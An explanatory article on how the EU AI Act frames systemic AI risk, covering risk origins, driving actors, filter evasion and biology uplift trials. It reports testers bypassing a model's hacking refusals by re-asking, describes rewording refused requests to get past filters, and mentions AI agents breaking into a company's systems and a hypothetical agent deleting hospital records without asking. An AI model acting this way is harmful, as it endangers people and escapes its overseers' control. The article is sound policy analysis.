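# The nature of systemic AI risks: origin, actors, intent, novelty, and probability and severity

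## What a systemic AI risk is, and the five dimensions used to describe it

In European Union law, a systemic AI risk is a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce these risks. Before assessors can measure a risk or choose a remedy, they have to identify what kind of risk it is. One way to do this is to answer five questions: where the risk originates, who drives it, whether anyone intends the harm, whether it has happened before, and how probable and severe it is.

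The five questions come from *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, November 2024), which listed them among eight "dimensions" of a risk's nature. The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's obligations. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, chose independent experts to chair the drafting. The drafters later revised the text heavily, and the final version, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025), omits the list, so providers are not bound to answer the questions. They are still a workable way to describe a risk, because a provider that wants to test for a harm or prevent it will need most of the answers anyway.

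### The legal definitions

The European Commission's *Article 3* page, an online copy of the Act's definitions, defines "risk" as the "combination" of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The definition, in Article 3(2), does not specify how to combine the two, so an assessor may multiply them to get expected harm or plot them on the two axes of a grid. Article 3 does not define "harm" itself. The closest it comes is its definition of a serious incident, which covers death and serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of the law on fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

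Article 3(65) defines systemic risk more narrowly. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard changes as models improve, since a skill that only the leading models have this year may be common in two years. The Act also sets a fixed threshold. Under Article 51(2), reprinted in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations of a computer.

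On a plain reading, the word "specific" excludes from the definition any harm that a much weaker model could do just as well, however serious. The chairs applied this test in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), when they cut large-scale illegal discrimination from the short list of risks that every signatory had to treat as systemic. They stressed that some of the risks they had considered for that list were serious, but judged that other parts of the AI Act or other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, dealt with them better.

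A systemic risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". That impact can come from the models' reach, meaning how widely people and businesses use them, or from negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. These effects may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", so the Act can include harms that have not happened yet, even those without precedent.

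The last condition is that the impact can spread "at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the company that provides the model, through the companies that build it into products, to the people who use those products. A defect in one widely used model reaches every tutoring service, coding assistant and customer helpline that runs on it, and the makers of those products may be unable to fix it.

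### Three meanings of "systemic"

The term "systemic risk" was first used in finance, where it means the danger that a whole system breaks down. For example, one bank fails, its creditors cannot pay their own debts, and lending dries up across an economy. The AI Act's definition does not require such a collapse. If a frontier model gave a small group the decisive help needed to release a pathogen, the risk would be systemic under the Act even if every market and ministry kept working. The *Second Draft* came closest to the financial meaning where it told providers to consider single points of failure that arise when a whole system relies on a small number of models.

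The International AI Safety Report 2026, a research review by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "systemic risk" in a third sense. It puts misuse and malfunction in separate categories and reserves "systemic" for the effects of widespread deployment, such as those on employment. The pathogen case is therefore misuse in the Report, although the EU's AI Office treats it as a systemic risk. Mass unemployment fits the Report's systemic category easily, but an assessor working under the Act would first have to show that the risk is specific to the most capable models. The five dimensions were written for the Act's meaning of the term.

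### Types, nature and sources

Article 56 of the Act calls for a code that identifies the type and nature of systemic risks, including their sources. The chairs arranged the *First Draft* under those three headings.

A type of risk is the danger itself. The chairs listed six types: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control over powerful autonomous models; the automated use of models for AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Sources give rise to a risk, alone or together. They include a model's capabilities (what it can do), its propensities (what it tends to do, such as deceive) and its affordances (what its setting lets it do, for example through access to tools), along with social conditions such as the number of people willing to misuse the model. The nature of a risk consists of the attributes that affect how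 people can assess and mitigate it. For example, cyber offence is a type of risk, a model's skill at finding software flaws is a source of that risk, and a gang's intent to exploit that skill is part of the risk's nature.

Under "nature" the draft had these five dimensions, with the following values:

- Origin: model capabilities, or model distribution (how the provider releases the model and who can get hold of it).
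- Actors driving the risk: a state, a group, an individual, an autonomous AI agent (a system that acts with little human direction), or none, where nobody can identify a clear actor.
- Intent: intentional or unintentional. Unintentional risks include misalignment, in which a model pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers or users did not intend.
- Novelty: precedented or unprecedented.
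- Probability-severity ratio: low impact with high probability, high impact with low probability, or high expected impact.

The remaining three were a risk's velocity (gradual, sudden or continuously changing) and visibility (overt or covert) as it materialises, and the course of events (linear, recursive, compound or cascading).

The chairs described these values as "neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive". An assessor may therefore give one risk two values on the same dimension, as when a state supplies tools to a criminal group, and may add values missing from the list. Origin needs additions most. The draft lists only capabilities and distribution, but a model that deceives its users because of a flaw in its training poses a risk that stems from a propensity.

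The taxonomy's categories of nature and sources overlap considerably. The chairs defined sources broadly enough to include actors "and their intentions or activities", and the detailed list of sources also includes capabilities and release strategies. Origin, actors and intent therefore appear twice in the same taxonomy. Probability and severity were not new either, because together they make up the Act's definition of risk. Novelty is the only one of the five dimensions that the draft did not cover elsewhere. The duplication matters little in a working description, where an assessor can record the actor under either heading without losing anything, but it is more awkward in a legal text, and later versions had less of it.

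### How the list changed from draft to draft

The section on the nature of risks went through four versions in about eight months.

| Version | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| *First Draft*, November 2024 | Eight dimensions: origin, actors, intent, novelty, probability-severity ratio, velocity, visibility, course of events | Describe a risk for assessment and mitigation |
| *Second Draft*, December 2024 | Four considerations: high velocity, compounding or cascading effects, irreversibility, asymmetric impact | Pick out which risks are systemic |
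| *Third Draft*, March 2025 | Six considerations: the same four, plus specificity to advanced capabilities and significant impact | Help select systemic risks beyond four named ones |
| Samwald and colleagues, July 2025 | Three essential characteristics: specificity to high-impact capabilities, significant impact on the Union market, spread at scale. Six contributing characteristics: dependence on capability, dependence on reach, high velocity, compounding or cascading effects, difficulty of reversal, asymmetric impact | Inform the identification of systemic risks |

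"Asymmetric impact" means that a few actors or events can cause harm out of proportion to their number.

The decisive change came between the first and second drafts. Every risk can be described on each of the original dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether it has a precedent. The later items are characteristics that only some risks have, and each is a reason to treat a risk as systemic. Intent doesn't help with that, because an accident can be as systemic as an attack. It does matter a great deal when choosing a remedy, and the chairs knew this. In the general principles at the front of all three drafts, they wrote that measures might need to differentiate between intentional and unintentional risks. Their note on the changes to the taxonomy gave no reason for removing the five dimensions, but the list's new purpose probably explains why they did.

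In a box it added to the *Second Draft*, the AI Office pointed out that "systemic risk" has to mean the same for every provider, including those that never sign the Code, and that some of this material might therefore fit better in official guidelines. The chairs kept the considerations in the Code but dropped a set of practical tests, such as whether established methods for assessing a risk exist, from the *Third Draft*. The Commission presented that draft on 11 March 2025, according to CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

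The Code of July 2025 does not contain the five-part list, and no provider has to fill it in. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that the EU published in July 2026, removes the Commission's power to approve codes of practice by implementing act, a type of binding decision. The reason given in Recital 41 is that codes have limited legal effect and following one creates no presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators need not assume the provider has complied with the Act. Providers may still rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate.

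### The steps of assessment, and where a risk profile enters

Samwald and colleagues set out a four-step process: identify the risk, analyze it, decide whether it is acceptable, and mitigate it if it is not. A provider must go through the full process at least before placing a model on the market. In the Code, "assessment" means the first three steps.

To identify systemic risks, the provider first lists the risks that could stem from the model. It starts from five broad types (public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and considers past incidents and information about similar models. It then decides which risks are systemic by examining their characteristics. The provider doesn't have to make this decision for four risks that the Code specifies as systemic for every model within its scope: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or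 accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each systemic risk, the provider writes risk scenarios, which are specific sequences of events through which the risk could lead to harm.

To analyse a systemic risk, the provider gathers background information that does not depend on the particular model, tests the model, traces how harm could come about, estimates its probability and severity, and continues monitoring after release. The estimate may be a single word such as "critical", a cell in a grid of probability against impact, or a range of percentages for probability with a range of euros for severity.

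The provider decides whether the risks are acceptable using criteria it has set in advance, usually risk tiers defined mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie above the level the model has reached. The provider must also allow a safety margin, since tests may miss some of what a model can do and users may find ways around its safeguards. If the risks are acceptable, the provider may go ahead. Otherwise it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards such as filters on inputs and outputs, and start again from risk identification.

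A risk profile describes one risk by its values on the five dimensions. It is first used in identification, where the Code requires the provider to analyse relevant characteristics of each risk, "such as" its nature and its sources. Because "such as" makes the list non-exhaustive, the analysis can also cover the five dimensions. The four specified risks count as systemic whatever the analysis finds.

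The profile is more useful when the provider writes scenarios. A scenario has to show who or what sets events off, whether they act with a purpose, and how the model contributes, so its writer must decide on actor, intent and origin whether or not an official list mentions them. The glossary of the *Third Draft* made this link explicit by defining a scenario as an aid to characterising the type, nature and sources of a risk. These choices also affect the analysis. Samwald and colleagues require testers to be as skilled at drawing out a model's abilities as the misusers in the relevant scenario, which makes a scenario about a state more demanding to test than one about a lone amateur. Novelty affects how much the provider can learn from incident records. The entry for probability and severity is only a guess until the provider has made its estimates, and test results may overturn the other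 entries as well.

An invented case shows what a profile looks like. A criminal gang uses a general-purpose model to find unknown flaws in software that many hospitals share, locks the hospitals' records and demands payment. The risk belongs to the type "cyber offence", and an assessor might describe it as follows:

- Origin: model capabilities (finding and exploiting flaws) and model distribution (the gang can get access).
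- Driving actor: a group.
- Intent: intentional.
- Novelty: precedented, since gangs extorted hospitals before such models existed, though an attack on hundreds of hospitals at once might have no precedent.
- Probability and severity: high impact with low probability, as a first guess.

Suppose instead that the hospitals run AI agents built on the same model, and that the agents delete the records while clearing storage space. Patients suffer much the same harm, but the driving actor is now an AI agent and nobody intends the outcome. Vetting customers before giving them access is a sensible precaution against the gang, but it would not prevent this harm, because the provider would approve the hospitals.

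## Origin: what the model can do and how it is distributed

The gang in the hospital example needs two things from the provider: a model that can find flaws in software, and access to that model. The first draft named these as the two origins of a systemic risk, "model capabilities" and "model distribution". A provider may keep the model on its own servers and answer requests through a website or a programming interface. Or it may publish the weights, the numbers learned in training that make the model work, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model.

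Many risks depend on both a model's capabilities and its distribution. To separate the two, an assessor can hold one fixed, vary the other and see whether the risk changes. Suppose a gang uses a model to attack hospitals. If the attacks would be rarer or less damaging with a weaker model offered on the same terms, capabilities contribute to the risk. If the risk would also fall with the same model offered only to the hospitals' own security teams, distribution contributes too, and the assessor records both.

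Sometimes only distribution makes a difference. If last year's much weaker model would work just as well for the gang, the risk probably fails the AI Act's specificity condition. The capability half of the test is therefore also a rough check on whether a risk is legally systemic.

Distribution is easy to confuse with reach. Samwald and colleagues call a risk "reach-dependent" if it increases with the model's reach. Bad medical advice is an example, because every extra user is another possible victim. By contrast, a gang that wants to misuse a model needs only one copy. A developer can keep tight control of a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, but it has no control over a model whose weights it has published, even if few people use it.

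### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much distribution can matter when capability stays the same. Suppose people make 200 attempts a year to use a model for a serious attack. An attempt succeeds 2% of the time if the model helps, and never if it doesn't. The provider can host the model behind filters that block 95% of attempts, or publish the weights, in which case attackers remove the safeguards and all 200 attempts get help.

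| Distribution | Attempts that get help | Expected successes a year | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, 95% blocked | 10 | 0.2 | 18% |
| Open weights, safeguards removed | 200 | 4 | 98% |

Publishing the weights multiplies the expected successes by twenty, from 0.2 to 4, although the model is no more capable. A better model that raised the success rate from 2% to 6% would triple both figures, to 0.6 if hosted and 12 if open. The hosted model would need a 40% success rate to do as much harm as the open one does at 2%.

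The two factors multiply, so if either were zero, none of the four successes would occur. There is therefore no sensible way to divide the successes into a share from capability and a share from distribution. This is a good reason to record every origin that passes the test instead of picking the "main" one.

The 95% is the least reliable number here because it treats each attempt as a single try. Suppose the attempts come from 200 people, each of whom rewords a refused request and tries again, up to ten tries in total. If every try has an independent 5% chance of getting through, about 40% of them get help, and the expected successes rise from 0.2 to 1.6. A host can limit this by closing the accounts of people who keep trying, but that doesn't stop anyone running a downloaded copy.

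Refusals can be easy to bypass in open-weight models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking exercises, and that testers got past this by asking again a few times. AISI pointed out that monitoring, filters and bans depend on control over access, and people who hold the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse. A provider can release a hosted model's weights at any time but cannot recall the copies afterwards.

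Open release also has benefits. AISI mentioned that users can protect their privacy by running a model without sending data to its developer, and that some safety research requires the weights. People disagree about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* (2026) described how Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, used one called GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls that overstated, because a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. The disagreement is partly about who is defending. A software company with its own security staff can put a new model to work quickly, but for hospitals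 the critic's point seems stronger.

### How long a restriction can help

The worked example also assumes that attackers cannot get an equally capable model elsewhere. Once they can download one, keeping this model behind filters achieves much less. How long a restriction helps therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed models in general ability by about four months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published this estimate on 29 May 2026, using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test was generous to open models, since it counted one as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of statistical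 resamples of the scores. Requiring a strictly higher score raised the average lag to six months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The true gap between open-weight and closed models may be wider. Epoch AI noted that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. It also noted that closed laboratories do not always release their best models. Public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, according to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong.

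For cyber skills alone, AISI found that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The leading open model in its tests was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short exercises in skills such as finding flaws and reverse engineering, it performed about as well as the best closed models of February 2026. In a simulated break-in to a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI treated the break-in as weaker evidence because it had only a few tests of that kind and nobody was defending the simulated network.

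Other estimates of the cyber lag are close to this. Lyptus Research put it at about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest figure, dated 16 October 2026, which puts Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind. A few months can still mean a large difference in skill. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. AISI cautioned that its result does not predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jump it saw in two closed models in April 2026.

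In the worked example, the hosted model leads to 3.8 fewer successful attacks a year than the open one, or about 0.3 a month. A lag of four to seven months therefore prevents between 1.3 and 2.2 attacks in total. Attackers then switch to an open model and the rate returns to four a year, unless defenders have used the lag to prepare (AISI calls it "preparation time"). If defenders halve the attackers' success rate before the open model arrives, they prevent two attacks a year from then on. Within about a year, this prevents more attacks than the delay did.

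Publishing a security fix before shipping it to users can help attackers. In an Epoch AI study published on 29 October 2026, GLM-5.3 turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

These lags can change. A single leading developer could close the gap by publishing its model's weights. AISI also warned against applying its cyber result to other capabilities, so the lag for biological weapons may not be the same few months. The "distribution" entry in a risk profile should be dated, because a restriction may matter far less several months later.

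### Why two origins were too few

The other hospital case, in which AI agents delete patient records while clearing storage space, doesn't fit either of the draft's two values well. The agents can delete files, but so can almost any software. The hospitals are legitimate customers, so distribution worked as intended. The risk would still change a great deal if the model were less prone to deleting files without asking, or if the hospitals gave the agents read-only access or kept copies of the records elsewhere.

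The Code of July 2025 covers all of these. In Appendix 1.3, Samwald and colleagues list 37 potential sources of systemic risk: 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other factors. Distribution is only one of the last 13. If an assessor divides that last group into affordances and context, there are four possible origins, and the same test works for each.

| Origin | Examples in the Code | A change that tests for it in the deletion case |
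|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Offensive cyber skills, long-horizon planning, use of tools | Use a model too weak to operate the records system |
| Propensities | Discriminatory bias, "hallucination", misalignment with human intent | Train the model to ask before deleting |
| Affordances | Access to tools and computing power, release and distribution, level of human oversight | Give the agents read-only access |
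| Context | Number of users, balance between attack and defence, vulnerability of the affected environment | Keep copies of the records offline |

The draft's chairs had also listed most of these factors, but called them "sources" of risk. In a risk profile, a source is a particular factor, and an origin is the broad heading it belongs under. The gang's attack has at least four sources: the model's skill at finding flaws, the provider's lax checks on customers, the software that so many hospitals share, and the gang itself. The first three belong under capabilities, affordances and context, respectively. The gang is already in the profile as the driving actor.

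Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) catalogued many more sources than the Code does. For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, they screened 1,781 documents from academic databases and kept 86, from which they drew 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources. Some sources are technical, such as opaque networks and the speed at which AI systems operate. Others have more to do with people failing to notice a harm, not knowing who is responsible for it, or working under rules that don't cover it. The researchers concluded that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually.

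The catalogue works best as a checklist. Uuk and colleagues recorded the sources discussed in the literature and deliberately did not judge their plausibility, so inclusion among the 50 is not evidence that a source matters much. This first version also relied on only a rapid review of the papers. Still, legislators had already taken a similarly broad view in Recital 110 of the AI Act, which the team reproduced. It links systemic risk to a model's reliability, security, autonomy and access to tools, as well as to its capabilities and release, and states that the risks can arise at any stage of the model's life.

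### The objection that harm begins in deployment

Some critics think even a longer list would be the wrong starting point, because large-scale harm comes from how people use models and how systems interact. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), a summary of the company's comments on the first draft, argued that the draft almost entirely missed the most likely route to systemic harm: companies deploying immature AI, or using it where it doesn't belong, on an unprecedented scale. One example was AI-written code failing in critical systems and causing an outage like the one after the security firm CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024. Another was a model that summarises people's histories for an agency deciding on their unemployment benefits. The summary also argued that persuasion and manipulation depend too much on context for evaluations of the model alone to be useful.

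Hugging Face has a stake in this, since rules that apply to models regardless of their use are a heavy burden on the small and open developers it serves. Its argument about deployment is still good. The comments' dismissal of loss of control as "speculative" is less convincing now that OpenAI's agents have broken into the company's own systems.

A more systematic version of the objection comes from Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. In finance, they point out, decades of research on systemic risk have concentrated on how institutions affect one another, while the AI Act looks for the danger in the capabilities of the most advanced models. It may therefore miss a small model built deep into critical infrastructure and catch a huge one that hardly anybody relies on. They distinguish four levels at which systemic risk can arise:

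- Single model: hundreds of products depend on one model, so its biased outputs turn up in hiring, lending and content moderation at once.
- Multiple models: institutions use models with similar training data or designs, which then fail together, as when trading systems all sell in a falling market.
- Model and platform: a platform spreads what a model produces, as happened when xAI's Grok generated non-consensual intimate images at scale on X.
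- Model and institution: an institution builds a model into its decisions, as when police forces use predictions that repeat old biases about where to patrol.

Risk at the level of multiple models is the hardest for a provider to assess. If three banks each use an AI model that misreads one market shock in a hundred, and the errors are independent, all three will misread the same shock one time in a million. If the models learned from the same data and always err together, it will happen one time in a hundred. A provider that tests its own model will measure a 1% error rate in both cases. It can't measure the correlation that makes the ten-thousandfold difference, because it doesn't have the other providers' models to test.

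Defenders of model-level assessment can reply that only the provider trains the model, sets its safeguards and decides who gets access. When a flaw affects hundreds of products, the provider can often fix it once for all of them. The Code also considers the model's context. Samwald and colleagues include interactions with other AI systems and the vulnerability of the affected environment among the sources of risk. They ask providers to consider, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the software into which others may build the model, and they require tests to match the expected conditions of use, including the tools the model will have. Hugging Face's term "context-agnostic" was a little harsh, since even the first draft's chairs had accepted that assessors can often judge a risk best by considering how people might deploy the model.

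This reply works well at the single-model level and reasonably well where a provider knows which platforms and institutions its customers run. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their own systemic risks. The reply is weakest for the three banks. A provider can list "interactions with other AI models" in its assessment and still have no way to measure them, because the information is spread among its competitors and their customers. The Code also doesn't cover small models embedded in important systems, even if their failure would have serious consequences.

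An assessor can agree with the critics about where such harms arise and still begin with the model. In the deletion case, the provider can test how readily its agents delete files and make them ask first. The provider probably won't know whether a particular hospital keeps backups. The profile should still list context as an origin and note that the hospital, not the provider, can change it.

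## Actors: states, groups, individuals, AI agents or no one

The driving actor is whoever moves a risk towards harm. In one of the hospital cases it is a criminal gang, and in the other it is the AI agent that deletes the records. The Code's first draft also listed a state, an individual and "none" as options.

An assessor can't learn much from an actor's category alone. An angry amateur with a laptop and an angry employee of a high-security laboratory are both individuals, but only the employee has access to the laboratory's samples. If a risk has more than one actor, the assessor should also note what each contributes.

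### What to record about a human actor

The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30), last revised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2012, set out a scheme for describing attackers in computer security long before the AI Act. It lists four types of threat source: adversarial, accidental, structural and environmental. ("Structural" here means failing equipment and software, which is not how AI researchers use the word.) Adversaries can be individuals, groups, organisations or nation-states, and the guide separates individual outsiders from insiders. The assessor rates each adversary's capability, intent and targeting (how narrowly it focuses on a particular organisation).

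NIST wrote the guide for organisations that want to know who might attack them, so it has no entry for the number of adversaries. That number matters a great deal when the risk is to a whole society. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists the "potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" among the sources of systemic risk. If the assessor divides capacity into skill and resources and adds access, the threat profile has five entries: number, skill, resources, motivation and access.

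| Entry | What the assessor records | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Number | How many people or organisations could plausibly act | Number of actors |
| Motive | What they want, how badly, and what deters them | How often they try |
| Skill | Training and practical experience | How often they succeed |
| Resources | Money, staff, equipment and time | Both |
| Access | Whether they can reach the model, the materials and the target | How often they succeed |

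Successful biological attacks are very rare. One reason, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, is that people with the motive seldom have the expertise and resources. David Manheim, a risk researcher quoted in the article, says terrorism is rare simply because most people don't want to do it. In TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*, Seth Donoughe of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio says lack of expertise was a major reason why past attempts to make bioweapons failed.

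Suppose, to use invented numbers, that in a country of 50 million, one person in 10,000 wants to carry out such an attack and one in 1,000 has the skill. If motive and skill are unrelated, 5 people have both. If an AI model could supply all the missing skill, the number would be 5,000. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has essentially this worry. Transformer quotes him on the danger of giving expertise to "malicious (but otherwise average) people". He also fears that people who already have the expertise could do more damage with AI's help. An assessor needs separate profiles for the two groups, because a model that helps one may do little for the other.

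### The attackers a provider has to plan for

The Code defines one kind of human attacker in detail. "Non-state external threats" are hostile operations by non-state actors roughly comparable to a team of ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. These actors already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target organisation.

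The attackers in this definition want to break into the AI provider's systems, for example to steal the model's weights, so the definition doesn't cover customers who misuse a model they have paid for. Each provider must set a Security Goal that names the threat actors its defences are meant to stop, including non-state external threats, insiders and any "other expected threat actors". A state's intelligence service can easily spend more than EUR 1 million, so a provider that expects one to target it has to plan for a stronger attacker than the definition describes.

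The hospital gang could use the model as a customer or steal its weights. As a customer, it has to get past the provider's vetting and filters. If it steals the weights, neither safeguard protects anyone, and the risk becomes much like that of an open release. The two scenarios involve the same actor, but their profiles differ in the "access" entry.

For misuse, the Code requires testers to match the misusers' skill at drawing out a model's abilities, which is called elicitation, but it gives no headcount or budget. Elicitation can involve careful prompts, further training, extra computing time or software that lets the model use tools. A state might do all of these, while an amateur might only type questions into a chat window. Matching the misuser is a minimum, since the Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation in every case, so the results can overstate what an amateur would get from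 the model.

### Counting successes

With a threat profile, an assessor can make a rough estimate of how many attacks succeed in a year:

expected successes = number of actors × attempt rate × success rate

The attempt rate is the average number of attempts per actor per year, and the success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. NIST's guide similarly separates the likelihood that an adversary starts an attack from the likelihood that the attack does harm.

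Suppose 10,000 individuals and 5 states might attempt a biological attack. This example compares their chances with and without a new AI model, and all its numbers are invented.

| | 10,000 individuals | 5 states |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | 1% | 10% |
| Attempts a year | 100 | 0.5 |
| Success rate without the model | 0.01% | 40% |
| Success rate with the model | 0.1% | 45% |
| Expected successes without the model | 0.01 | 0.2 |
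| Expected successes with the model | 0.1 | 0.225 |
| Increase | 0.09 | 0.025 |

Once the model is available, states account for more than twice as many expected successes as individuals, but the model adds more than three times as many expected successes among individuals as among states. The rankings differ because the total includes attacks that would have succeeded without the model, which make up 0.2 of the 0.225 expected successes a year for states. The increase depends only on the number of attempts and the change in the success rate. The model raises the success rate by five percentage points for states, which make one attempt every two years, and by less than a tenth of a point for individuals, who make 100 attempts a year.

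Which figure to use depends on the decision. A provider deciding whether to release the model needs the increase, because withholding the model can't prevent the other attacks. A health ministry deciding how much vaccine to stockpile needs the total, since patients need treatment whether or not the attacker used AI.

The formula counts successful attacks but ignores how much harm each one does. If a state's attack did four times as much harm as an individual's, states would have the larger increase as well. The example also assumes that the model doesn't change how often people try. If easier attacks tempted more people and individuals' attempt rate rose from 1% to 2%, their expected successes would reach 0.2 a year, an increase of 0.19. No one has good data on attempt rates. Sella Nevo of the research organisation RAND, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, says it is not known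 which actor will try to exploit AI's biological capabilities first.

A few actors can cause harm on a large scale. The Code covers this under "asymmetric impact", which means harm out of proportion to the number of actors or events behind it. A pathogen release by one group that harms 100,000 people is asymmetric. If 100,000 fraudsters each cheat one person, the number of victims is the same but the impact is not asymmetric. Stopping 90% of the fraudsters prevents about 90% of the harm, whereas stopping nine of ten groups that could release a pathogen makes an attack less likely, but an attack by the tenth would be just as bad. Because the definition includes events, it can also apply to an accident, such as one faulty update that disables thousands of hospitals.

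### How much AI helps a novice

Uplift is the increase in an actor's chance of success or in the harm the actor achieves. By 2025 there was good reason to think AI models might give novices a lot of uplift in biology. A researcher writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recalls that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a written test can't show whether a beginner with a chatbot could do the laboratory work.

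*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). They worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The models were the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology questions. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

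The five tasks together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was completion of the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing an adeno-associated virus, a type common in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to find the right materials in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

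Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI greatly reducing the success rate, making no difference, or more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because very few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore weak evidence that AI gives no uplift, but better evidence against the very large uplift they had planned for.

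Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group had the higher completion rate at 21 of 22 smaller steps. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI raised success by a factor of 1.42 on a typical task (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.32 on the core sequence (0.69 to 2.35).

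These estimates can change the ranking in the worked example, which assumed that AI made individuals ten times as likely to succeed. With a factor of 1.32, their expected successes would rise by only 0.0032 a year, from 0.01 to 0.0132. Even at 2.35, the top of the interval, the increase would be 0.0135, about half the states' 0.025. The increase for individuals exceeds that for states only if AI makes individuals more than 3.5 times as likely to succeed. The comparison is rough, since the states' numbers are still invented and laboratory tasks are only part of an attack.

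*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Both studies appeared in February 2026, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with newer models.

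The most likely explanation for the gap is that answering a question is only part of doing an experiment. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. The models also often generated wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A later analysis of the participants' chats by SecureBio and RAND, listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, also found that the models often gave bad advice, and suggested that a lack of hands-on knowledge was not the only obstacle.

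This affects how long the result will hold. A better model won't improve anyone's manual skill, but it may well stop recommending the wrong DNA fragment. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, a repeat with 2026 models could find considerably more uplift. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But they also supplied the laboratory and materials and let people do the tasks separately, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed.

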